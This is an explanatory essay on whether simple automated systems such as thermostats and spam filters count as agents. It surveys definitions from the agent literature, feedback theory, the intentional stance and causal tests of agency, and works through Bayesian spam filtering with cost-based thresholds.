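# Do Spam Filters, Call Screeners and Trading Algorithms Count as Agents?

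## The question and the two meanings of "agent"

Many consumer programs act for people without consulting them at the time. In a single working day, a mail service might move thirty of a woman's messages into a junk folder she rarely opens, following a rule she couldn't state. Her phone might answer a call from an unknown number, ask the caller for a reason, and hang up when none is given. Her brokerage's software might sell part of her savings because a share price has dropped to a figure she entered last winter and has since forgotten.

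Whether spam filters, call screeners and trading algorithms count as agents depends partly on how they work and partly on the meaning of "agent", a word computer scientists borrowed from everyday language. *What is an agent?*, a 1990s survey of software agents, gives up on a consensus definition partly because researchers do not own the term, which everybody already uses for travel agents and estate agents.

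### Acting, and acting for someone else

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed ten definitions then in use among researchers and found two ordinary meanings behind them. An agent is "one who acts, or who can act", or else "one who acts in place of another with permission". In the first, the acting sense, an agent senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. In the second, the representative sense, an agent acts in place of someone else, the principal, with the principal's permission. Evidence that a mail filter pursues a goal is not evidence that it acts for its user, or the reverse, because the first claim describes the filter and the second describes its relationship to the user.

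If "agent" means something that acts, the definition has to include a goal, or nearly everything qualifies. In *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, Barnard and Simon (2003) consider a "broad" conception on which a thing acts whenever it plays any role in explaining a change in some system. Glaciers, forest fires and molecules then all count as agents. Their "narrow" conception includes only things capable of goal-directed action. They admit that they cannot reliably say which things those are, but they keep the distinction because a glacier is surely not an agent in the way a football player is, even if both can uproot a young tree.

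Franklin and Graesser thought that the representative sense depends on the acting sense, because whoever acts in place of another acts. But either sense can apply without the other. A bacterium satisfies their definition of an agent and has no principal. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a game-playing program that trains against itself and is an agent, though nobody holds a mandate over it. Computer viruses, which Franklin and Graesser list as a class of software agent, run on machines without the owners' permission.

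Conversely, a system can be authorised to act for someone without being an agent in Ferreira's sense. When a tenant sets up a standing order to pay the rent on the first of every month, each payment counts as the tenant's own, even though no human pressed a button that morning. But the order depends only on the date and the account balance, so it would pay the rent even if the flat had burned down the night before. Ferreira holds that a system, whoever authorised it, is an agent only if it has all five of these elements at least in part: perception, intent, some weighing of what matters in the situation, constraint, and feedback. The standing order fails this standard because it has no way to assess whether the payment still makes sense.

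Franklin and Graesser's inference is valid only if "acts" means no more than "does something". Under their own definition, acting also requires sensing and a goal, and a thing can stand in for a person without acting in that fuller sense. The legal definition in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) also requires the agent to consent to the relationship, and it is not obvious that software can. The distinction between acting and representing someone has lasted. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, reports that an advocacy group now uses "agenticity" for a system's ability to achieve goals with little supervision, and "agentiality" for how far it has real authority to represent its user.

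### Rules, permissions and settings

The programs in the opening example have several features in common, and it is easy to run these together.

A rule-bound system follows a fixed procedure instead of planning afresh in each case. People may have written the procedure, or a computer may have learned it beforehand from examples. A car park barrier can use both kinds. Its camera software learned to read number plates from photographs, and a hand-written rule lifts the arm if the plate is on the list of paid tickets. Neither part makes a new plan for each driver.

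Whether and how a system is permitted to act is separate from whether it is rule-bound. Under case-by-case direction, a human instructs or approves each action, as when a banking app holds a transfer until the customer taps "confirm". With a standing permission, the user authorises a whole class of later actions once, as when a customer signs a direct debit that lets the electricity company collect whatever each month's bill comes to. An accountant with a power of attorney works under a standing permission but still thinks about every case, while the car-park barrier is completely rule-bound and has no authority from the driver.

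Default settings make standing permission harder to identify than the direct debit example suggests. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request for its services. Someone whose mail service filters junk from the day she opens the account may never have made such a request. She accepted the terms of service, which is a weaker form of permission. The provider, the company that builds and runs the system, may also differ from the person the system serves. Ferreira separates these roles, so that a vendor can hold the power to shut a program down while a customer holds the mandate under which it acts.

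A goal parameter is a setting, such as a temperature, a price limit or a threshold, that fixes what the system aims at. The share price that the investor typed in herself in the opening example is one. An implicit goal parameter is one that the user never stated, because a designer chose a default, the software inferred it from her behaviour, or it is built into the design. For example, a navigation app may show the fastest route by default. The user may have preferred to save fuel or avoid the motorway, but the app minimises travel time until she changes the setting, and many drivers never look for it.

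The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), similarly covers systems that work towards "explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, illustrates the distinction with a self-driving system. Its programmers tell it to obey traffic rules, and the objective of protecting lives is implicit in those rules, though the system does not "know" it. This distinction depends on whether anybody programmed the objective in directly, which is slightly different from whether the user stated it. A junk-mail threshold can be explicit for the engineer who set it and implicit for the people whose mail it sorts. On the OECD's account, even an implicit objective can be traced to a human who began the system's development, so if the user did not choose a setting, somebody else usually did.

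### Three definitions from the 1990s

Most later discussion of software agents goes back to three definitions from 1995 and 1996, and they let in very different things.

The widest definition comes from Russell and Norvig's (1995) *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in a textbook that some 200 colleges and universities were using the year it appeared. There, an agent is anything one can regard as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and changing them through effectors, such as hands or motors. Everything the agent has perceived so far is its percept sequence. A table that pairs every possible percept sequence with an action describes the agent completely, at least from the outside. A later edition of the chapter, with the same title, applies this to a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The vacuum cleaner perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. If the square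 is dirty, it sucks up the dirt. Otherwise, it moves to the other square.

Nothing in that table mentions a goal. Russell and Norvig note that goals need not exist inside the agent, since they may only describe the standard people use to judge its design. Barnard and Simon, by contrast, hold that an agent must be able to represent a goal to genuinely pursue it. Much of the later disagreement about simple systems is about whether this is required. If a program reliably produces a result but contains nothing that represents that result, it is goal-directed on the first view and only appears to be on the second.

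Russell and Norvig accepted that their definition of an agent is broad. They treat a clock as a degenerate agent, one whose percept sequence is empty, and a calculator's square-root function as a very simple one. They meant the concept as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. The later edition adds that one could view a pocket calculator as choosing to display "4", though this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. Franklin and Graesser objected that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, then receiving input is sensing, producing output is acting, and every program is an agent.

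A definition like that does little to separate one kind of software from another. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reads it as covering thermostats, and contrasts it with the view in many disciplines that deliberation with an internal model is a hallmark of genuine agency. The textbook also gives a more demanding description in *What Is AI?*, from the opening chapter of the fourth edition. It says that all programs do something, but people expect computer agents to operate autonomously, perceive their environment, persist over a long period, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals.

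Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, offered a list of properties instead. Their "weak notion" of agency, which they considered fairly uncontentious, has four:

- autonomy: the system operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language;
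- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: beyond responding, it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

Clocks don't qualify because they don't react to their environment, and calculators don't because they never take the initiative. The definition still covers a wide class of things. Wooldridge and Jennings describe a typical one as a self-contained background process on a computer. Their "stronger" notion, common among AI researchers, adds concepts usually applied to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation.

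Two of the four properties are hard to pin down. One is social ability, which Wooldridge, in a later textbook chapter also titled *Intelligent Agents*, says takes more than exchanging data. It också requires negotiating and cooperating with others who have their own aims. By then he had also moved social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness into the definition of an *intelligent* agent. A plain agent needed only to be a computer system in some environment, capable of acting autonomously there to meet its design objectives. One of his examples is xbiff, a small program that watches a user's mailbox and changes an icon when there is unread mail. So a mail-watcher that would struggle to meet the 1995 list, which Wooldridge co-wrote, counts as an agent under his definition a few years later, though not an intelligent one.

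The meaning of "autonomy" varies in the same way. Wooldridge and Jennings use it to mean that a system runs without human intervention, while Russell and Norvig use it to mean that a system's behavior depends more on its own experience than on its designer's knowledge. Russell and Norvig give the example of a clockmaker who foresaw a customer's trip to Australia and built in a mechanism to change the time on the right day. The clock would behave perfectly, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the clockmaker. By their standard, a program that follows fixed rules may have no autonomy, even if it runs unattended for ten years.

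### The payroll program and the spell checker

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. On their definition, an autonomous agent belongs to some environment, which it senses and changes over a period of time. It follows "its own agenda", and what it does now affects what it will sense later. The system doesn't have to choose its agenda, since goals "designed in by some other agent" qualify. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent where there is no light. They accept a thermostat as an agent at the low end of the class, but remark that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes.

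Franklin and Graesser repeatedly use payroll software to test rival definitions of "agent", and several definitions don't clearly exclude it. IBM, for example, required that an agent act for a user with "some degree of independence", and Franklin and Graesser wonder whether a payroll program would qualify if it started itself on a certain day of the month.

The payroll program fails their definition in two ways. One could say that it senses by reading hours and salaries and acts by issuing payslips, but the payslips would not normally change what it reads next time. It also does not operate over time, because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until the next call. A built-in timer might fix the second problem but not the first.

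The word "normally" matters here. A payroll program that keeps a running total of the year's tax will read in March a figure it wrote in February, so on a literal reading its output does affect what it later senses. Franklin and Graesser do not discuss this. They could reply that the running total belongs to the program's memory, not its environment. That seems reasonable, but then whether the program is an agent depends on where one draws the line between the two. They had found the same weakness in Russell and Norvig's definition.

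Their other example is a spell checker. If a writer starts it from a menu after finishing a document, it is not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program. But a spell checker that watches her type and corrects mistakes on the fly "might well be an agent". It keeps running for as long as she writes, and each correction changes the text it goes on to monitor. Both checkers may use the same dictionary and catch the same errors, so the task does not determine whether a program is an agent. Product names mostly describe tasks, so a customer can learn from the name "spam filter" what the software does, but not whether it runs continuously or whether its output ever comes back to it as input.

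Franklin and Graesser suspected that each of the ten definitions they reviewed had grown out of the examples its author had in mind, and they said the same of their own. They had started from humans, most animals, some mobile robots, and programs that "live" in operating systems or simulated worlds, then asked what these share. A definition built that way is good evidence of what its authors already called agents, but weaker evidence about cases they had not considered. *What is an agent?* is harsher about the software industry, saying that its arguments for calling its products agents were mostly circular. Wooldridge and Jennings feared that "agent" would end up as a "noise" term.

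### The word after language models

The examples have since changed. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024 companies had begun to market "AI agents" as the next big advance, many of them language-model agents. In these, a large language model chooses the next action, usually with access to software tools. Mitchell and colleagues define an AI agent by its ability to make plans that fit the context. Bent would not call systems agents if they only react or keep no memory from one input to the next.

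A mail filter with a fixed rule probably doesn't count as an agent on those terms. In the mid-1990s, however, it was close to a standard example of one. Franklin and Graesser mentioned "email filtering agents" as an ordinary kind of software agent, and Wooldridge and Jennings opened their article with an imagined assistant that sorts its owner's messages by importance.

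## Thermostats and whether feedback is enough

A household thermostat is simpler than a mail filter because it measures one quantity and works one switch. Franklin and Graesser count it as an agent, but only barely. Philosophers and engineers have disagreed since the 1940s about whether such machines really pursue goals or only behave in ways that people naturally describe as goal-seeking. The dispute is about "agent" in the sense of something that acts, and it doesn't settle whether the thermostat represents anybody.

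### The control loop

Suppose a household turns the dial to 20°C. That figure is the set point, an explicit goal parameter. The thermostat also has a switching band, a range around the set point within which it leaves the boiler as it is. If the band is one degree wide, a cold evening goes like this:

1. The room cools to 19.5°C, the bottom of the band. The thermostat closes a switch and the boiler starts.
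2. The radiators warm the room. It passes 20°C and nothing changes, because the reading is still inside the band.
3. At 20.5°C the thermostat opens the switch and the boiler stops.
4. The radiators are still hot, so the room drifts up to perhaps 20.8°C before it begins to lose heat.
5. The room cools to 19.5°C again, and the cycle repeats.

Without a band, a reading that wavered between 19.9°C and 20.1°C would start and stop the boiler many times an hour. The manufacturer normally chooses the band's width, which makes the band an implicit goal parameter. The household asked for 20°C but gets anything from 19.5°C to about 20.8°C.

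The band also gives the thermostat a very small memory. At exactly 20°C the boiler may be on or off, depending on which edge of the band the room's temperature last crossed.

### Purpose as the correction of error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that some machines have purposes because they are controlled by their own errors. The idea came out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to narrow the gap between their current state and a goal.

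In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. They admitted that this was vague, and used feedback to tighten it. Under negative feedback, how far an object is from its goal controls what it does next. A clock has no purpose by this standard because its hands aren't heading for any final position, although its designer had a purpose in making it. A torpedo that homes in on its target does have a purpose.

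The account also covers people. On this view, someone who lifts a glass of water selects a purpose, and the muscle movements follow. In patients with a diseased cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Because a machine that overcorrects its course misses its goal in much the same way, Rosenblueth and his co-authors suggested that the cerebellum controls feedback in the nervous system.

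Their definition also avoids the old objection that purposes make a future event cause an earlier one. A thermostat responds to the present difference between the reading and the set point, not to the room's temperature half an hour from now.

Rosenblueth and colleagues don't use thermostats as an example, but a heating system fits their definition well. The wall thermostat alone fits it less well, because they call only active behaviour "purposeful", and behaviour is active only when the object itself is the source of the energy it puts out. An object that only controls energy outside itself, like a soaring bird, behaves passively. A wall thermostat is a switch, and the heat comes from the boiler. So on a strict reading, the purpose belongs to the whole heating system and not to the thermostat alone.

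The Sun is a difficult case for the view that feedback is enough. If its core runs slightly hot, the core expands and cools, which slows the nuclear reactions. If the core runs slightly cool, it contracts and heats up again. The Sun supplies its own energy and corrects its own deviations, but hardly anyone would say that it is trying to stay at a certain temperature. A defender of the 1943 account could reply that nothing in the Sun represents the target, whereas turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature at which the room settles. I think most people would accept that reply, but a goal-seeking system would then need a goal parameter as well as feedback, which is closer to Barnard and Simon's demand that an agent represent its goal.

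Early philosophical critics mainly disputed the essay's method, which judges purpose from an object's inputs and outputs without looking at what happens inside. Taylor was one of them, though he called the essay "highly original and provocative" in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*.

### Three beliefs and one goal

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, went beyond purposes and wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". In a later draft, McCarthy (1983) gives the thermostat exactly three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), a programmer's blog series, adds a single goal, that the room should be OK. In the example above, the thermostat "believes" the room is too cold below 19.5°C and too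 hot above 20.5°C.

For McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine that it would give about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. He ascribed mental qualities one at a time, and refused to argue with anyone who said that a machine must do something more before it could have any. So a thermostat can have a belief about the room without having beliefs about its beliefs or a sense of humour.

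McCarthy accepted the objection that anyone with a program's complete listing can work out everything it will do without mentioning beliefs, but he gave six reasons to mention them anyway. Three of the reasons are that people often can't observe a program's current state, that a full simulation might be a billion times too slow, and that someone can often find a fault by asking what false belief the machine has.

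The first two reasons hardly apply to a thermostat, since anyone can hear the switch click, but the third does. Suppose a house is freezing and the boiler won't start. A heating engineer who notices a hot lamp below the thermostat might say that the thermostat thinks the room is warm. Thinking of it this way, she can check the sensor instead of taking the boiler apart, and she doesn't have to suppose that the thermostat has experiences.

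The three beliefs don't fully describe the thermostat's state. At 20°C it "believes" the room is OK, but the boiler may be on or off, depending on which edge of the band the room crossed last. Someone who knows the switching rule and the thermostat's history can predict better than someone who knows only its beliefs and goal. This is consistent with McCarthy's view that mental descriptions are always incomplete, even when the machinery underneath is fully determined.

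He also proposed a test to distinguish a deliberate action from something that just happens. An output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. A thermostat seems to pass. At 19°C, it turns the heating on if the dial is at 20, but would have left it off if the dial were at 17. This makes "deliberate" a very weak word, since the test varies only the machine's aim and doesn't check whether its action would still achieve the aim.

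### The objection from physics

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett on two strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means predicting its behaviour from the laws of physics and its make-up. Taking the intentional stance means treating it "as if it were a rational agent" and working out what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. On this approach, a system counts as an agent to the extent that the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well.

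Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. The stance fails for a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly.

One objection is that the thermostat is no different from the stone. Anyone who knows the rule "on at 19.5, off at 20.5" can predict it at least as well as someone who talks about its desires, so attributing desires to it adds nothing. But if a complete mechanical explanation ruled out agency, it would presumably rule out human agency too, since people are also physical systems. Dennett replies that the difference is one of degree. As a machine gains sensors and ways of acting, a mechanical description gets longer while a description in terms of goals stays short, and real beliefs don't suddenly begin at any point in the series.

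Orseau and colleagues give an example at the opposite extreme from a thermostat, the policy network in the go-playing program AlphaGo. The network can play at a high level by reacting to each position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" describes it in one line.

I find the reply convincing about AlphaGo but less so about thermostats, partly because physics isn't the main alternative way to predict a thermostat. Dennett described a third strategy, the design stance, in which one predicts a thing by assuming that it will work as its maker intended. A householder who has read the leaflet can expect the boiler to start at 19.5°C without calculating how the sensor expands. Attributing beliefs and desires to the thermostat would save her almost no further effort, so if a thing's degree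 of agency depends on how useful such attributions are, a thermostat has very little.

### A mouse on the ice

Usefulness depends on the observer as well as the system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) looks instead for an experiment on the system. It starts from Dennett's idea that an agent acts for reasons. A rock of the right size may block a pipe, but it would not be bigger if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. So, on the paper's definition, a system is an agent if it would change its policy (the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does) if its actions had different effects.

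Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which can try to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it aimed with probability p = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that aims right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70, and a mouse that aims left gets it with probability 0.30.

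| Ends up where it aims (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Chance of cheese, aiming right | Chance of cheese, aiming left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If an experimenter moves the cheese, so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, a mouse that knows this will start aiming left. If she instead makes the ice so slippery that p falls to 0.25, the mouse should also aim left, to slip right. If she does both, it should aim right. A small change, such as a fall in q from 0.9 to 0.8, doesn't test the mouse, because aiming right is still the better choice.

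To make this exact, Kenton and colleagues use two layers of variables. The ordinary variables record which way the mouse aims, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese in one trial. Each has a mechanism variable that sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism is p for the mouse's final position, q for the cheese, and the mouse's own decision rule for its aim. Pushing the mouse to the left in a single trial changes an ordinary variable, while changing the ice for every trial, so that the mouse can learn, changes a mechanism. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes.

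Two further checks separate real goals from side effects. In the first, the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, so that the mouse is equally likely to be fed wherever it ends up. If it then ignores changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. In the second, she makes the mouse's aim have no effect. If its rule for aiming still changes, the rule can't be changing for the sake of its results. If the mouse behaves as expected, the procedure marks its aim as a decision and getting the cheese as what it values. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method correctly identifies the agents in a system under some further assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available rule.

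### The rewired heater

If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat set to 20°C will still switch it on at 19°C and leave it on as the room falls to 18°C. The colder the room gets, the further it is from the temperature at which the heater would switch off. An agent that understood the change would turn the heater off at once, and perhaps use it on hot days. The thermostat's rule stays the same, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it isn't an agent.

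The same rewiring turns negative feedback into positive feedback, because each correction now increases the error. On the 1943 account, the heating system therefore loses its purpose even though the thermostat hasn't changed.

Thermostats adapt in the sense that their output changes with the temperature, but their rule stays the same. If someone opens a window, the boiler might run for forty minutes an hour instead of fifteen, because the rule "on at 19.5, off at 20.5" is applied to different readings. Kenton's test requires the rule itself to change. The thermostat does receive evidence of the rewiring, because the temperature falls while the heater is running, but its rule makes no use of that evidence.

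The result changes if the designers count as part of the system. If they had known that the heater would cool, they would have built a thermostat that worked the other way round. So the thermostat together with the process that created it adapts, and passes. Kenton and colleagues call it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

I think this mostly moves the problem from the system to its designers, who are people and would pass the test even if they had never built anything. Almost any artefact will pass if its designers are included in the system. A rock that rolled into a pipe by chance fails, while an identical rock that a mason cut to fit the pipe passes once the mason is included. So the wider test separates designed things from accidents, but it doesn't separate agents from tools. The intelligence seems to be the maker's,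 as with Russell and Norvig's self-adjusting clock.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the choice of variables. In one example, they consider a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if the readings are left out, it becomes the goal. They regard each result as reasonable for someone who models the situation that way. But this means we can't say whether a thermostat is an agent until someone specifies what is in the model.

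The same reasoning applies to trained software. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, to earn more. Engineers usually freeze the parameters after training. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but say that the finished policy generally isn't one, because it no longer adapts when its actions start to have different effects. On this view, AlphaGo's policy network, a model case for the intentional stance, is in the same position as a thermostat, and so is any classifier that a company trains once and doesn't update.

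Frozen parameters don't always settle the matter. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, point out that large language models adjust their responses to the conversation so far without changing their parameters. If a user mentions that the "archive" button now deletes files, a language-model agent may stop pressing it. A thermostat could do something similar if an engineer gave its program a fixed rule to reverse the switch whenever the room gets colder while the heater is on. That thermostat would keep working after the rewiring without any change to its program. Whether its policy changed or it had one larger policy all along depends on whether one treats the rewiring as a new situation or as one more input. The test gives a clear answer for the mouse because the experiment comes in separate trials, whereas a thermostat runs continuously through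 the winter.

### Explaining by goals or by mechanism

Orseau and colleagues had earlier turned the intentional stance into a calculation that uses only a record of what a system did, without rewiring it. They compare "device" explanations, which are rules from inputs to outputs, with "agent" explanations, which consist of a goal and the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. D is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the device explanations, and G is the same average over all the goals. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is G / (G + D).

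They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it, which still allows about 100 trillion rules. An agent could have one of four goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation overwhelmingly favoured a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 for an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because so few simple rules would have got it there at all. Random movement was rated 92% likely to be a device, though neither explanation fitted it well.

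Orseau and colleagues' method also classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, although they admit that one may be tempted to say it wanted to avoid the walls. Avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals they allowed, so the calculation didn't include that explanation. The result therefore depends on which goals the observer thinks to include.

They discuss a thermostat only informally, without running the calculation on it, and put it "on the knife edge". The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so neither is the better explanation.

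One of Kenton and colleagues' two objections to this approach is that very simple settings offer little behaviour to compress. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, no goal could describe its behaviour more briefly than the choice itself. This is a problem for one trial of the mouse, but less of one for a thermostat, which reads the temperature and switches the heating thousands of times over a winter.

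The other objection is that the method considers only what a system does, so it may mistake a lucky accident, like the rock in the pipe, for an agent. I'm less sure about the rock, because "it stays where it is" is at least as short as any goal one might give it, so the device explanation should at worst tie with the agent explanation. The general objection is stronger. In a house where nothing ever goes wrong, a thermostat and a careful person at the boiler switch could produce the same record, and no analysis of that record could tell them apart. After the rewiring, the records would differ, and the thermostat's would fit the device explanation much better. Orseau's method can use that evidence if the fault occurs while someone is watching. In Kenton's method, the experimenter causes the fault, which gives a firmer answer but requires access that the owner of a sealed product seldom has.

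### Thermostats that learn

A learning thermostat sets its own schedule from the household's behaviour. Suppose that for two weeks somebody turns the dial up to 20°C at 6:30 every weekday morning and down to 16°C at 10:30 at night. The thermostat records this and begins to make the changes itself. Some models also learn how quickly the house warms up. If the room needs 45 minutes to reach 20°C, they start the boiler at 5:45. The schedule is an implicit goal parameter because nobody stated it.

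On the feedback account, the answer is still yes for the heating system as a whole, but the kind of purpose changes. Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguish an amoeba, which merely follows whatever it is reacting to, from a cat that runs to where the mouse is going to be. An ordinary thermostat is like the amoeba. One that starts the boiler at 5:45 so that the house is warm by 6:30 makes a modest prediction.

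McCarthy had already said yes, and now there are more beliefs to ascribe, such as that today is a weekday or that the house takes 45 minutes to warm. These are also more useful than the original three. An owner who wakes to find the boiler running at 5:45 can't tell why from the dial, but "it thinks we get up at half past six" explains it.

For the same reason, the intentional stance saves more effort than it did, and Orseau's comparison may no longer be so close. A few months of steady routine wouldn't decide it, because a weekly timetable is still a short rule. But if the household changes its hours and the heating follows, no single timetable fits the whole record, while the goal of having the house warm when people want it still does. That would favour the agent explanation, provided the observer had included that goal among those considered and had no simple rule for how the timetable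 updates.

Under Kenton's test, whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on what it learns. One that only copies the dial fails, even though its rule changes. If somebody disconnected the boiler, so that the thermostat no longer affected the room, it would still change its schedule whenever the household moved the dial. This is the second check from the mouse experiment, and it shows that the thermostat isn't changing its schedule to bring about a result.

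A thermostat that learns how long heating takes does better. If the boiler loses half its power, the room warms more slowly, and the thermostat adjusts by starting earlier. Its rule has changed because its actions have a different effect. This is the only clear change from no to yes, and it applies only to the starting time. Miehling and colleagues treat this kind of agency as a matter of degree and say an ordinary thermostat has neither adaptation nor a model of its actions' effects. By their criteria, the learned warm-up time would count as a small amount of both.

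The program still fails with the rewired heater unless a designer has planned for that fault. If it can only treat the fault as slow warming, it will start the heater earlier each morning, and the household will wake up to a colder room.

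## Spam filters and goals hidden in a threshold

Like a thermostat, a spam filter compares a reading with a set figure and then does one of two things. It estimates how likely a message is to be spam, and if the estimate is above a threshold, it moves the message to the junk folder. The threshold reflects a judgement about how bad it would be to lose a real message. Hardly any mail users have thought about that judgement or know their filter's threshold, whereas a householder can read a thermostat's set point on the dial.

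### From hand-written rules to Bayes' rule

Early filters followed handwritten rules, such as "if the subject line contains FREE, move the message to junk". Later filters added up points. SpamAssassin, a free filter that many mail administrators installed, gives each rule a score and by default marks a message as spam when the total reaches five. Spammers could get past a rule by changing a spelling, so people had to keep writing new ones.

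Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, had a computer learn the signs of spam from mail already sorted into junk and good mail. It counted how often each word appeared in each group. It also used some hand-picked phrases and facts about the message, such as whether the sender had a university address. The resulting naive Bayes classifier combines these counts using Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, the rule starts with the odds that any message is spam and, for each word, multiplies them by how common the word is in spam divided by how common it is in good mail.

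Suppose that 60% of the mail reaching an account is spam, so the odds that a message is spam are 60 to 40, or 1.5, before anyone looks at it. A message arrives with the words "refund", "click" and "invoice".

| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of good mail with the word | Ratio | Odds of spam so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 12% | 2% | 6 | 1.5 × 6 = 9 |
| click | 30% | 5% | 6 | 9 × 6 = 54 |
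| invoice | 3% | 5% | 0.6 | 54 × 0.6 = 32.4 |

"Invoice" lowers the odds because it is more common in good mail. Odds of 32.4 to 1 are a probability of 32.4/33.4, or 0.97.

The result also depends on the starting odds. In an account where only 20% of the mail is spam, the same three words give odds of 5.4 to 1 and a probability of 0.84. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence. Spammers who write "refund" probably tend to write "click" as well, so the second word adds less evidence than it would if the two were independent, and 0.97 is likely too high.

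Paul Graham, a programmer, made the method popular with his essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002). He had spent about six months writing rules before he tried statistics, and then found that the word "click" alone would have caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his good mail. His filter learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. It scored each new message on the fifteen words that gave the strongest evidence either way, and treated any score above 0.9 as spam.

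Large mail providers now train much bigger classifiers and combine them with information about the sender, but these classifiers are still rule-bound. In *Improving Text Classification Resilience and Efficiency with RETVec* (2023), Google reported that a new component in Gmail's classifier, built to cope with deliberate misspellings, had raised the detection rate by 38% and cut false alarms by 19.4%. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, a help page for bulk senders, lists some of what Google measures about them, including the reputation of the internet address they send from and their spam rate, which is the percentage of their messages that recipients mark as spam by hand.

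### What a lost message costs

A filter can make two mistakes. It can deliver spam, which costs the reader a few seconds, or it can block a good message, which might cost her a job offer. Let the first mistake cost 1 and the second cost λ (lambda). If a message has probability p of being spam, delivering it costs p on average and blocking it costs λ(1 − p). Blocking is cheaper when

p > λ(1 − p), or p > λ/(1 + λ).

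The filter should block a message when the odds of spam exceed λ. The message above had odds of 32.4 to 1.

| λ | Threshold, λ/(1 + λ) | What to do with the message at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Block |
| 9 | 0.9 | Block |
| 99 | 0.99 | Deliver |
| 999 | 0.999 | Deliver |

A filter set for λ = 9 and one set for λ = 99 can have identical word counts and compute the same probability that a message is spam, yet one can block the message and the other deliver it, because λ sets how much losing a legitimate message matters.

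The right λ depends partly on what the filter does with suspected spam. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) suggested a λ of 1 for a filter that only flags the message, 9 for one that returns it and asks the sender to try another address, and 999 for one that deletes it. Sahami and colleagues had also used a threshold of 99.9%, which corresponds to a λ of 999.

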